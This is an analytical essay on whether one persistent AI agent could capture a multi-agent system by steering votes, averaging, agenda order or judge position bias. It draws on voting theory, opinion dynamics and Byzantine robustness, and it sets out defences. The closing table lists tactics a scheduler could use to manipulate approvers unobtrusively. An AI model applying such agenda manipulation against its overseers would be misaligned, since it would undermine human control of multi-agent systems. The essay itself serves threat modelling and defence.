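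*The Hot Mess of AI*, which Sohl-Dickstein co-authored, measured noise in models' answers instead of relying on opinions. Hägele and colleagues asked models the same question at least 30 times to separate bias from variance. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming tasks that unit tests could grade, and questions about safety. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time to a question about disconnecting it.

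Longer reasoning went with more erratic errors, possibly because harder questions take longer. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same science question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced this share in every model except Sonnet 4, but the reduction was much smaller than the difference between the halves.

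They also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the target, and as size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the right direction sooner than they learned to follow it consistently.

If this holds for agents, a scheduler that runs for a month might lose track of Larch before it got far. The paper concludes that future AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would support Drexler's conclusion for a reason he did not give, since the component's own inconsistency would hinder capture, rather than the checks around it.

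But capture needs only one persistent component, and composites have many parts. If each part independently has a chance *q* of being persistent, the chance that at least one of *n* parts is persistent is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one agent has the leaning is about 10% for 100 agents and 70% for 1,200. These percentages assume that the agents are independent, which copies of one model are not. The true chance could therefore be much lower, but if the leaning appears in one copy, it may appear in all of them.

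The paper also gives two reasons to expect bias to matter more over time. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. A company that averages answers to make its agents reliable therefore does not remove any bias the agents share. The researchers also worry that when developers specify the training objective badly, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve. If so, a persistent wrong goal is more likely to come from the objective developers specified than from an accident of training.

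### Replies to the hot mess paper

The critic RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objected mainly to the word "incoherence". The paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent. He asked why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue a goal against his interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this does seem a much better position to be in, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments to predict how superintelligent systems will fail. Sohl-Dickstein has a point about this example, because the bias is tiny. But the paper's measure cannot show that the bias is tiny, because a model with a large bias and a still larger variance can get the same score.

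One of the paper's authors conceded part of the criticism, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that the paper sometimes overstated what the results imply for alignment. RobertM also disputed the findings on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models were more coherent on four of the five groups of questions. He also thought the small models that imitated an optimizer had shown a lack of ability, which is little evidence of what a capable model would try to do.

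*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* criticizes the comparison between longer and shorter attempts. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long chain can justify several. The variance would then come from the questions rather than the models.

A commenter under RobertM's post raised the problem that matters most for capture, which is that the best strategy is often random. A good rock-paper-scissors player, for example, varies its moves on purpose. A scheduler might use a bug report to push Larch one week and a cost estimate the next, and its actions would look erratic even though they all served the same end. Measuring variance in single answers would miss this, but the goal swap would detect it because it measures where the program ends up.

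A defender of the paper replied that the erratic failures it reported are still some evidence against the idea that models' skills carry over to new situations better than their good aims do. If that idea were right, the failures should be consistent, because a capable system with a wrong aim would pursue it in much the same way each time. RobertM answered that a deceptive system could look friendly and erratic for as long as anyone was measuring it.

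The evidence may also soon be out of date, since developers are working to remove the incoherence. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposed replacing "intelligence" in the classic arguments about AI risk with intelligence multiplied by coherence. Training selects for both, and incoherent systems do poorly in the market as well as in any takeover attempt. A company would soon replace a scheduler that forgot its work every few days, and the replacement would be better at keeping any goal it had, including Larch.

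## Whether a small constant push outweighs a large amount of noise

A scheduler that keeps losing track of Larch will make little progress toward capture. Noise in the other 99 agents is less of an obstacle, because votes that point in no common direction mostly cancel out, leaving the effect of a vote that never changes. Whether this is enough for capture depends on how the composite combines many decisions into one result. It may count votes, average numbers or let agents copy one another, and a constant push has much more effect under some of these rules than under others.

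### One bloc among random voters

Lionel Penrose worked out the simplest case in 1946, when the founding of the United Nations had raised the question of how many votes each country should have. In his set-up, as Felsenthal and Machover describe it in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), a "resolute" bloc always votes together, and everyone else is "indifferent" and votes at random.

Count each vote for Larch as +1 and each vote against it as −1. The votes of *n* random voters add up to 0 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √*n*. A bloc of *b* voters shifts the total by *b*, so it wins with a probability of about

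Φ(*b*/√*n*)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity comes out less than *x* standard deviations above its mean. With 10,000 random voters, the standard deviation is 100. A bloc of 100 therefore wins about 84% of votes and a bloc of 200 about 98%, though they make up only 1% and 2% of the electorate.

Penrose measured a bloc's power by how far its winning rate exceeds one half, and in a 1952 book he doubled that figure. The goal swap gives the same doubled figure. If the bloc of 100 switches from pursuing Larch to stopping it, Larch's success rate falls from 84% to 16%, a difference of 68 points.

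To succeed 84% of the time, a bloc needs 10 votes among 100 random voters, 100 among 10,000 and 1,000 among a million. The required share shrinks as the system grows, which fits Christiano's claim that large messy systems offer more openings. But a captor with a fixed number of votes gets weaker as the system grows, and one constant vote among 99 random ones wins only 54% of the time. A single vote has more influence in a small committee. If nine of the ten approvers in the accounting program flipped coins, half of all Larch changes would get the six votes they need if the tenth always voted for Larch, compared with a quarter if the tenth always voted against.

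The formula depends heavily on voters being independent. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. Under random voting, the chance that a single vote decides an election falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. In the data, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, because large elections are close less often than they would be under random voting.

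One extension they mention is to let all voters' chances of choosing a given side rise and fall together, for example with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 50%. Among 10,000 voters, this typically moves the total by about 1,000, ten times as much as independent coin flips. The bloc of 100 then wins about 54% of the time instead of 84%. Agents that run on the same model may well behave like this, since whatever sways one copy is likely to sway the others.

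A constant lean against the bloc hurts it even more. If each of the 10,000 other voters opposes the bloc 51% of the time, the bloc of 100 wins only 16% of votes. Penrose's result therefore requires the other votes to be random, with no common lean at all.

The other voters may also organize, and two opposed blocs of equal size cancel each other out. In separate work on coalitions, Gelman calculated that the best bloc size for its own members is about 1.4√*n*, or 140 among 10,000 voters. A larger bloc would win more often, but each member would have less say in what it voted for. Gelman expects such groups to keep forming and breaking up as voters try to keep their power.

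### Adding up the rounds

One vote in 100 has little effect on a single decision, but a persistent component gets to vote many times. Say that in every round, 99 agents each nudge the accounting program one step towards Larch or one step away from it at random, and one agent always nudges it towards Larch. After *T* rounds, the constant agent has contributed *T* steps, while the random steps have a standard deviation of √(99*T*). The running total favours Larch with a probability of about

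Φ(*T*/√(99*T*)) = Φ(√(*T*/99))

which is 84% after 100 rounds and 98% after 400. The scheduler does better in the twelfth month than in the first, as Christiano's argument predicts, even though it never gains a second vote.

If a reviewer undoes a fraction *k* of the accumulated total in each round, the constant part levels off at 1/*k* steps and the standard deviation of the random part levels off at √(99/(*k*(2 − *k*))). When the reviewer undoes a tenth, these are 10 steps and about 23 steps, and the chance that the total favours Larch never rises above about 67%. An uncorrected program would reach that chance after 19 rounds.

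| Share of the total undone each round | Long-run chance that the total favours Larch |
|---|---|
| none | approaches 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 57% |

The reviewer does not have to know that the scheduler exists, so this kind of suppression does not require the epistemic advantage that Christiano thought necessary. The reviewer does need a fixed reference point, because comparing each month's program only with last month's would mean accepting whatever drift had already happened.

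The calculation treats every push as reversible. A database migration usually isn't, and if the first large swing decides the outcome, the constant agent has had only a few rounds to influence it. On the other hand, the constant agent in the calculation has no tactics, while a real persistent component could save its effort for close decisions.

### Averaging, with and without an anchor

Agents may exchange estimates instead of votes. In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, every agent repeatedly replaces its view with a weighted average of everyone's views. Suppose 100 agents have equal weight and hold views on a scale from 0 (against Larch) to 1 (for Larch), with 99 starting at 0 and one at 1. If the agent at 1 averages like the rest, everyone is at 0.01 after one round and stays there.

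If that agent is instead committed, meaning it never changes its position but keeps influencing others, the gap between the other agents and 1 shrinks by 1% per round. They are halfway to 1 after 69 rounds and reach 0.99 after 459. The committed agent's view carries no more weight than anyone else's, and the others converge on it only because no other view stays fixed.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of 1990 adds anchoring, which is the weight a part keeps on its own task or starting view, whatever the others say. Let *a* be that weight and *p* the share of agents that are committed. The others, who started at 0, settle at

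*x* = (1 − *a*)*p* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*)

With one committed agent in 100 and an anchoring weight of 10%, *x* is 0.009/0.109, or about 0.083, so the others move only about 8% of the way, however long the process runs. With a weight of 1%, they would move about halfway.

Anchoring also changes the effect of group size. In a group of 1,000, one committed agent moves anchored agents less than 1% of the way to its position. Without anchoring, the larger group reaches the same position as the smaller one but takes ten times as long.

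An agent that is only slow to change its mind has no such protection. If every agent gives 90% weight to its *current* view and 10% to the group average, the committed agent still brings everyone to 1, and the group is halfway there after 693 rounds. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a version of the model where agents update probabilities. Without a pull back toward their initial opinions, the agents always end in consensus, and even with that pull, stubborn agents go on disagreeing only if old evidence fades.

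A bounded component is a good candidate for an anchored agent, since each task begins with a fresh instruction instead of the last task's compromises. This supports Drexler's position as long as the starting point stays fixed. But workers on a shared codebase also start from the existing code. If the group's views settle before each task ends, and the next task starts from the resulting views, the 8% moves add up, and the group has gone 58% of the way after ten tasks and 92% after thirty.

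In DeGroot's model and in Friedkin and Johnsen's, agents cannot notice that a colleague never changes its opinion and stop listening to it. Akbar and colleagues point to other models in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own. A committed agent would do worse in those models unless it began with modest demands.

### Copying a neighbour

In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions and repeatedly copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Physicists call a committed agent in this model a zealot, and the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) traces the idea to work by Serge Galam in the 1990s. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia placed one zealot in an infinite lattice of evenly split voters. Unlike a committed agent, this zealot can adopt its neighbours' opinion, but it keeps returning to the one it favours on its own.

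On a line or a flat grid, everyone comes to agree with the zealot. Each voter got their opinion from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and so on. Traced backwards, this trail is a random walk, which in one or two dimensions is certain to reach the zealot eventually. In three dimensions it may never reach the zealot, so the zealot's influence falls in proportion to 1/distance. In one of Mobilia's worked cases, a voter about three steps away sides with the zealot only 51.7% of the time.

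Even when the zealot is certain to win, winning can take a very long time. By the leading terms in Mobilia's formulas, the average opinion of a voter ten steps from the zealot moves halfway from an even split to full agreement in about 110 units of time on a line and 10,000 on a flat grid. Moving 90% of the way takes about 3,200 units on a line and around 10²⁰ on a grid. A captor in a real composite would run out of time long before then, unless more direct connections shortened the path. When every voter can copy every other, the average opinion follows the same course as in DeGroot's model.

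Noise limits the zealot's influence here, unlike in a running total. Suppose 99 agents can all copy one another and the zealot, but 10% of the time each ignores the others and flips a coin. On average, about 54% of them then agree with the zealot, which is 8% of the way from an even split to unanimity. The algebra is the same as for anchoring, with the anchor at an even split. Each coin flip replaces an agent's opinion and erases any influence the zealot had on it, whereas the random votes in the running total left the scheduler's earlier contributions untouched.

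*Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) adds that a population with zealots behaves exactly like one without them in which random switching favors one opinion. Someone who saw only the votes could not tell whether one component had captured the system or the group leaned slightly that way without it. A goal swap could distinguish the two cases, because changing a zealot's opinion would change the direction of the lean.

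Opposing zealots are a much stronger defence than noise in the voter model. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, put zealots, who never change their opinion, on both sides. When everyone can copy everyone, each opinion's average share of the voters settles at its share of the zealots. A single zealot with no opponents eventually wins over every voter, but one facing nine opposing zealots wins an average of 10%, however many ordinary voters there are.

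They also found that the fluctuations around this average depend on the number of zealots and almost not at all on the size of the population. With one zealot on each side, every possible split is equally likely. With 32 on each side, ordinary voters stay within about six or seven percentage points of an even split two-thirds of the time, whether there are a thousand of them or a million. A handful of fixed opponents can therefore protect a very large composite from capture. But they also stop it from ever settling the question, which may amount to disruption if the program can use only one database.

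Rival zealots can produce results that none of them wants. *The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits* (Dornelas, Anteneodo and colleagues, 2025) models languages with two variable features, which agents copy separately. Zealots for two opposite combinations left the population with a lasting mixture of all four possible combinations. In the accounting program, if one camp wanted Larch with daily backups and its rival wanted Alder with weekly ones, some modules would end up with Larch and weekly backups.

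### Critical mass

Under linear averaging, each additional committed agent adds a little influence, and Akbar and colleagues prove that such a rule cannot produce a tipping point. Populations with an established convention can behave differently. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a population in which everyone holds opinion B except a small share of committed agents who hold A.

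At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener. A listener that holds only B and hears A then holds both opinions. If it next hears A, it drops B, and if it next hears B, it drops A. An ordinary agent therefore usually has to hear A twice in a row to convert to A. At the start, when only the committed agents voice A, the chance that an agent's next two messages are both A is 1 in 400 if 5% of agents are committed and 1 in 100 if 10% are.

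The critical mass is the share of committed agents at which a population abandons its established choice for theirs. Xie and colleagues calculated it as 9.79% for a very large population in which any agent can talk to any other. The share of the population that holds only the established choice falls from about 65% just below the critical mass to zero just above it.

A finite population always adopts the committed agents' convention eventually. Below the critical mass, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the population roughly squares it. The time grows only logarithmically above the critical mass. This boundary is less sharp in small groups. For 100 agents with nine committed, Xie and colleagues calculated a distribution with two peaks, one near the old convention and one near the new.

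A lone scheduler is only 1% of the accounting program, so under these rules it would need about nine allies or copies. It could also make up the difference by communicating more. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) let agents differ in how often they communicate and found that very active committed agents need about a tenth of the usual number. If that ratio held in a group of 100, one agent might be enough, and a scheduler whose messages reach every worker is about as active as an agent can be. They also found that partisan divisions can make it harder for committed agents to overturn the existing consensus, which again supports division as a defence.

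The effect of a constant push also depends on timing. In the model in *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012), strongly connected members hold a consensus for long stretches, during which a committed minority has a negligible effect. When the consensus breaks down, the same minority can convert the whole network to its view. A change in tax law that forced the agents to reopen old design choices could give a patient scheduler such an opportunity.

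In these models, an agent's only reason to prefer A or B is what the other agents say. That assumption fits naming conventions and file formats, but a reviewer who can run a speed test on Larch has evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. When agents can test a choice, the critical mass should be higher if the committed agents are wrong and lower if they are right.

### Faulty workers and robust rules

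Engineers of distributed systems plan for Byzantine faults, in which a part behaves in the worst possible way. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) considered many workers training one model. Each worker estimates the gradient, which gives the direction for adjusting the model, and a central server combines the estimates, usually by averaging. They proved that a single faulty worker can make any such average, weighted or not, take any value.

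For example, 99 agents estimate that a job will take 10 hours, and the faulty one wants the average to be 50. It reports 4,010 hours:

(99 × 10 + 4,010)/100 = 50

The worker has to know the other reports and be free to submit any number. If the server rejected reports above 100 hours, the worker could raise the average to 10.9 at most. DeGroot's committed agent needed hundreds of rounds because its values stayed on the same scale as everyone else's.

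An obvious repair, choosing the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, stops one faulty worker but not two. If 98 honest workers report 10 hours, one faulty worker reports 3,970 and its accomplice reports 50, the average of all 100 reports is 50. The report closest to the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so this method selects the accomplice's report.

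Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, assumes that at most *f* of *n* workers are faulty. It scores each report by its total squared distance to only the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest others and picks the report with the lowest score. To be picked, the accomplice's report would have to be close to 96 others, and it is close to none. Krum is proven to withstand *f* faulty workers if *n* > 2*f* + 2 and the honest estimates do not vary too much. With 10 faulty workers among 100, the spread of the honest estimates must be less than about one twenty-first of the length of the true gradient.

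No other rule can escape the effect of noise entirely. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that any robust rule needs an honest majority, *n* > 2*f*, and that its worst-case squared error is at least

*f*/(*n* − 2*f*)

times the variance of the honest reports. One faulty worker in 100 can therefore cause an error of about 0.1 standard deviations, and 40 can cause one of at least 1.4. They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular rule that averages several of the best-scoring reports, is robust. For 10 faulty workers among 100 and a version that averages 90 reports, their bounds put its worst error between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations. If the honest reports spread out twice as far, the possible error doubles.

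A captor could stay within this margin and push in the same direction every round, like the constant agent in the running total. In training, the damage is bounded because the honest gradients point back towards the honest optimum whenever the model moves away from it. If a composite adds up decisions without correcting for drift from its original aim, the damage can keep growing.

Krum also assumes a server that nobody can corrupt. Without one, the requirement is stricter. In the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982, generals must agree on a plan by exchanging messages, but traitors among them may tell different generals different things. If messages are unsigned, the loyal generals are guaranteed to agree only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors (*n* > 3*f*).

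If one of three generals is a traitor, the loyal generals may be unable to agree on a plan. A loyal general might hear "attack" from the commander while the other general reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either of them could be lying, and the loyal general cannot tell which. Among 100 agents, the loyal ones can be sure of reaching agreement only if there are at most 33 traitors. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit.

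This bound protects agreement among the loyal generals, but they can still agree on a bad decision. If a disloyal commander sends everyone the same order, the loyal generals will all carry it out. A scheduler that openly gives every worker the same Larch task is in a similar position. Agreement protocols therefore guard better against disruption than against capture.

### When division helps the captor

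Another weakness of robust rules is that even one faulty part can change the result a lot when the honest parts disagree widely. Suppose 50 agents estimate that a job will take 20 hours, 50 others estimate 80, and the company takes the median. One more agent can set the median to any number between 20 and 80 by reporting that number. If the hundred honest estimates had all been close to 50, that agent could hardly have moved the median.

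In a vote, one extra voter also always decides between two fixed camps of 5,000. But if the camps have 5,200 and 4,800 members, a bloc of 200 that joins the smaller one loses every time. Division is therefore a good defence when the rival camps keep influencing everyone else, as zealots do, or when one camp is clearly larger. It works poorly when the camps are evenly matched and the rule has to produce a single winner.

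Noise helps a captor most when small, independent decisions accumulate and nobody compares the total with the original aim, but it hinders a captor when it keeps replacing the opinions the captor has changed. For the accounting program, the arithmetic suggests that regular correction and firmly anchored tasks would do more to contain the scheduler than making the other 99 agents more consistent. However, none of these models includes pairwise majority votes among three or more options, so none can produce cycling, in which the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

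## Whether inconsistent group choices hand power to whoever sets the agenda

A scheduler with no vote can still steer a group if it decides which options the voters compare and in what order. Political scientists call this agenda control. It is most powerful when the group's preferences cycle, as the approvers' did over the payroll feature.

### Three votes that end where nobody wanted

Suppose three voters have to choose one of four databases, a, b, c and d:

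| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | c |
| 2 | c | a | d | b |
| 3 | b | c | a | d |

Three voters compare a with c, then the winner with b, then the winner of that vote with d. First c beats a, then b beats c, then d beats b, each time by two votes to one. The group ends up with d, although all three voters prefer a to d. Nobody voted by mistake. The group never compared a with d because a had already lost to c.

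Four options can come up in 24 orders. If the voters pick the option they prefer from each pair, c wins in ten of these orders, a and b in six each, and d in two. Whoever chooses the order can therefore make any of the four win.

The same thing can happen in the accounting program. Let a be the current database, c Alder and d Larch, and suppose that four approvers share the first voter's ranking, three the second's and three the third's. The winner of each comparison then gets at least the six votes required for a change. A scheduler can get Larch chosen by using the order above, or Alder by comparing a with b, then the winner with c, and then that winner with d.

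The outcome follows the scheduler's goal, as capture requires, but it may not last. If anyone called a vote between Larch and the old database, all ten approvers would vote to go back. The scheduler has to keep that vote off the agenda, and four other schedulers could put it on.

### What McKelvey proved

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) considers majority votes between points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as the hours a team spends on speed and on security. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. McKelvey showed that, unless there is a point that no other can beat, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other, however extreme.

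With an odd number of voters in two dimensions, such a point exists only if every line that splits the voters in half passes through it, which almost never happens. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. It requires of the voters only that their preferences are continuous and that no two of them agree exactly about any neighbourhood of options. The chain can end at a point that every voter likes less than the starting point, as it did with the four databases.

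These cycles arise because the approvers disagree on more than one issue. If all ten wanted exactly the same thing, an agenda setter would have no cycle to exploit.

McKelvey's theorem proves that a path exists, but not that a setter can find it or that the voters will follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what else a setter needs. The setter must know every voter's preferences and be free to choose the order of the options, their number and how much they differ. The voters must also choose sincerely between options they find almost equally good. McKelvey had recognized most of these limits.

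Feld and colleagues also worked out how many votes an agenda setter needs. They used the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the voters in half. If its radius is *r*, a single vote can move the outcome at most 2*r* further from its centre. Moving the outcome from a distance of 2 to 12 therefore takes at least five votes if *r* is 1, and at least 50 if *r* is 0.1. The fastest routes swing from one side of the space to the other, which reviewers would probably notice.

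A rule that allows only small changes makes this much harder. In one of Feld and colleagues' examples, *r* is 1 and a proposal may differ from the current version by at most 6. One vote can move the outcome only about 0.6 further out from a distance of 10, and only 0.2 from a distance of 30. Small steps were enough for a constant agent among random voters, but voters with stable ideals reject most small steps away from the centre. Feld and colleagues also expect the yolk to shrink, relative to the spread of opinion, as the number of voters grows. In this respect a larger composite would be harder to steer, whereas Christiano's argument implies the opposite.

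### Rules that restrict the setter

Voters can also defend themselves by looking ahead. Suppose the scheduler must announce all three votes in advance, and the approvers know one another's rankings. They can see that b would lose to Larch in the last vote, so choosing b in the second vote means choosing Larch. Alder and the old database would each beat Larch. The approvers therefore reject b whichever of the two it faces, so the first vote, between the old database and Alder, decides the outcome, and Alder wins.

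In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved that when the setter fixes the agenda in advance and the voters look ahead, the outcome cannot be an option that the status quo "covers". One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The old database covers Larch, so no order of these four options can make Larch win. The setter can still get any of the other three.

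Bounded components cannot easily use this defence. An approver that sees one pair of options, answers and stops has no later vote to anticipate, so it votes sincerely, which is what McKelvey's agenda setter needs. Short tasks may keep approvers from seeking power but also make them easier for a scheduler to manipulate.

A simpler rule is to bring in the status quo last, as British and American legislatures normally do. The final option must then beat the status quo directly. Only Alder beats the old database, so Larch cannot win even if the approvers never look ahead. But a scheduler can spread the sequence over three weeks, moving from a to c in the first, from c to b in the second and from b to Larch in the third. Each change beats that week's status quo. Here too, the approvers would need a fixed reference point, such as the original database.

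Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered a different restriction, under which the group votes on one issue at a time. Say three approvers want the following weekly hours of work:

| Approver | Hours on speed | Hours on security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |

Separate votes settle on the middle value for each issue, which is 10 hours of each. A package of 9 hours of each would beat this because it is closer to what the first two approvers want, but no proposal that changes only one number can beat it. Political scientists call such a result a structure-induced equilibrium, since the rules keep it stable when the voters' preferences alone would not. It holds only as long as the scheduler cannot decide on its own when to bundle issues.

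### Cycles are rarer than order effects

If three voters rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, produce a cycle. The figure approaches 9% as the number of voters grows. Real voters don't rank at random, and shared views make cycles less likely.

Language models that judge other models' work show the same contrast between rare cycles and common order effects. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 newspaper articles and four judges compare every pair of summaries in both orders. Among sets of three summaries on which a judge gave the same verdicts in both orders, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. This estimate is imprecise because fewer than 120 of 800 sets qualified in some conditions. It also covers only cycles in a single judge's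 verdicts, and ten consistent judges can still produce a cycle as a group.

When the judges had to choose a winner, reversing the order of the two summaries changed the verdict on between 24% and 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict most often. When the article came first, it almost always erred towards the first summary, and on about half of all pairs it chose whichever summary came first. If its other verdicts split evenly, moving an option from second place to first would raise that option's chance of winning from about 24% to about 76%.

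These errors would mostly cancel out and look like noise if the order were random, but once a scheduler controls the order, they all favor the option it chooses. The effect is probably strongest between options of similar quality, since Zarei and colleagues think judges rely on position when they see little difference. Letting judges answer "equal", and making them assess each criterion first, reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

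*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) asks the judge twice, once in each order, and picks at random if the answers differ. This turns the bias back into noise, although a scheduler could still choose which pairs to compare. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a criterion's position in the prompt also significantly affected scores in 58 of 60 tests.

Speaking order can affect the outcome of a debate. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one stronger model in a group with two copies of a weaker one, let them discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and took a majority vote. In cases where the two sides started with different answers and one of those answers won, the stronger model's answer won 80% of the time when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. This advantage may fade with discussion on other kinds of question.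 In the political debates of *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), speaking order shifted attitudes early on, but they tended to be the same by the closing remarks.

### Control of the only offer

An agenda setter can have power without a voting cycle or a biased judge if nobody else can make a proposal. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose the only offer, all three voted on it, and each group received a fallback payoff if it failed. In games with conflicting interests, 15 of GPT-4.1's 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each of those 15 left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited every group.

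A second set of games used the model Qwen3-Next-80B and always required unanimity. In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second vetoed it, so all three groups got the fallback. Majority rule would have passed the offer with the same votes.

Over 60 such games, the representative who stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Only six of the proposer's offers passed, compared with 31 when it could also see how many groups would gain from each plan. A veto therefore protected the weaker party but often left the group with no deal, which is closer to disruption than to capture. The proposer also failed to use most of its power, even though it knew everyone's payoffs, as McKelvey's setter must. Newer models would probably use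 the position better.

### Orchestrators

Some composites give one component control of the agenda by design. In *ODSA* (2026), an orchestrator directs workers that are fresh calls to the same model. Only the orchestrator has a memory, and it decides what happens next and when to stop. Each worker sees only the problem and the action the orchestrator assigns. Every answer still comes from a worker, so the orchestrator steers by choosing among their work. According to *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), the orchestrator operates behind the scenes in most deployed systems. An agent can also take on this role by itself, as one did in July 2026 when it assigned tasks to other agents.

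If nobody has specified a rule for combining the members' preferences, the coordinator may also choose that rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested this with models that made recommendations for groups. In one experiment, GPT's choices fitted a rule of adding up everyone's preferences 95.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for Qwen and 43.9% for Claude. Replacing the coordinator's model could therefore change a group's decisions even if neither model had a goal of its own.

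Workers also influence the coordinator. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that agents with the final say often gave more weight to their peers than to their own reasoning. A scheduler as easily swayed might stop favoring Larch after hearing from enough reviewers.

### Organizations without settled goals

McKelvey's voters know what they want, but *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organizations whose goals are vague and inconsistent. In these "organized anarchies", of which universities are the paper's main example, members don't understand how the organization works, and people drift in and out of decisions. Choices in such organizations are closer to noise than to cycling, and a further difficulty is that nobody attends to everything.

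Cohen and colleagues describe four separate streams: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice. They compare each occasion to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution can come before its problem, as when somebody has a computer to sell and looks for a use for it. Larch could be a solution of this kind, available before a slow report or a failed backup gives anyone a reason to use it.

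Their simulation has ten participants, ten choices and twenty problems, and runs for twenty periods. In each period, every participant works on whichever choice open to them seems closest to completion, and the problems move between choices by the same rule. A decision by resolution happens when the participants have put enough effort into a choice to cover all the problems attached to it. Decisions can also happen by oversight, before any problem has arrived, or by flight, when the problems leave for another choice. For example, a choice with three problems that need 2.2 units of effort each requires 6.6 units. If all three problems move to another choice, the requirement falls to zero and the decision goes through without solving any of them.

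Across 324 simulated situations, the organizations made an average of nine choices in ten but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. Important choices were less likely than unimportant ones to resolve problems. A major decision in such an organization can pass without much scrutiny, which would help a scheduler that had a Larch proposal ready.

But the simulation is weak evidence for that. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran it and found that its participants move in lockstep, which contradicts the fluid participation the theory describes. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, point out that the program has no separate solutions, only a number that multiplies everyone's effort, so it can't show whether a solution that stays available until an opportunity arises does well. Their version,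 which treats solutions as separate objects, reproduced the main insights, though a few of the original results appeared to be artefacts of the 1972 program.

In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) had groups of four people play a smaller version of the model. Most followed a strategy consistent with the model, but their behaviour varied more than the model's. The players had no conflict of interest, so the experiment did not test what happens when one member has a separate goal.

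### How to influence an organized anarchy

In *Leadership and Ambiguity*, Cohen and March recommend eight tactics for such a member. Maister's *Garbage Can Decision Making* (1983) summarizes the tactics and applies them to law firms and other professional partnerships. The last column of the table applies them to the accounting program.

| Tactic | Why it works among people | What the scheduler could do |
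|---|---|---|
| Spend time | Whoever does the work has the most information and gets a hearing | Read every proposal and brief the approvers |
| Persist | A proposal that fails today may pass tomorrow | Bring Larch back after each rejection |
| Exchange status for substance | Many members care more about recognition than about the decision | Little, unless agents earn rewards for credit |
| Let opponents take part | They learn what is feasible | Ask Larch's critics to cost the alternatives |
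| Overload the system | Nobody can stop every proposal | Submit dozens of small Larch changes |
| Provide garbage cans | A decoy topic absorbs unrelated complaints | Open with a debate about file names |
| Manage unobtrusively | Nobody fights over minor administrative changes | Introduce a report template that assumes Larch |
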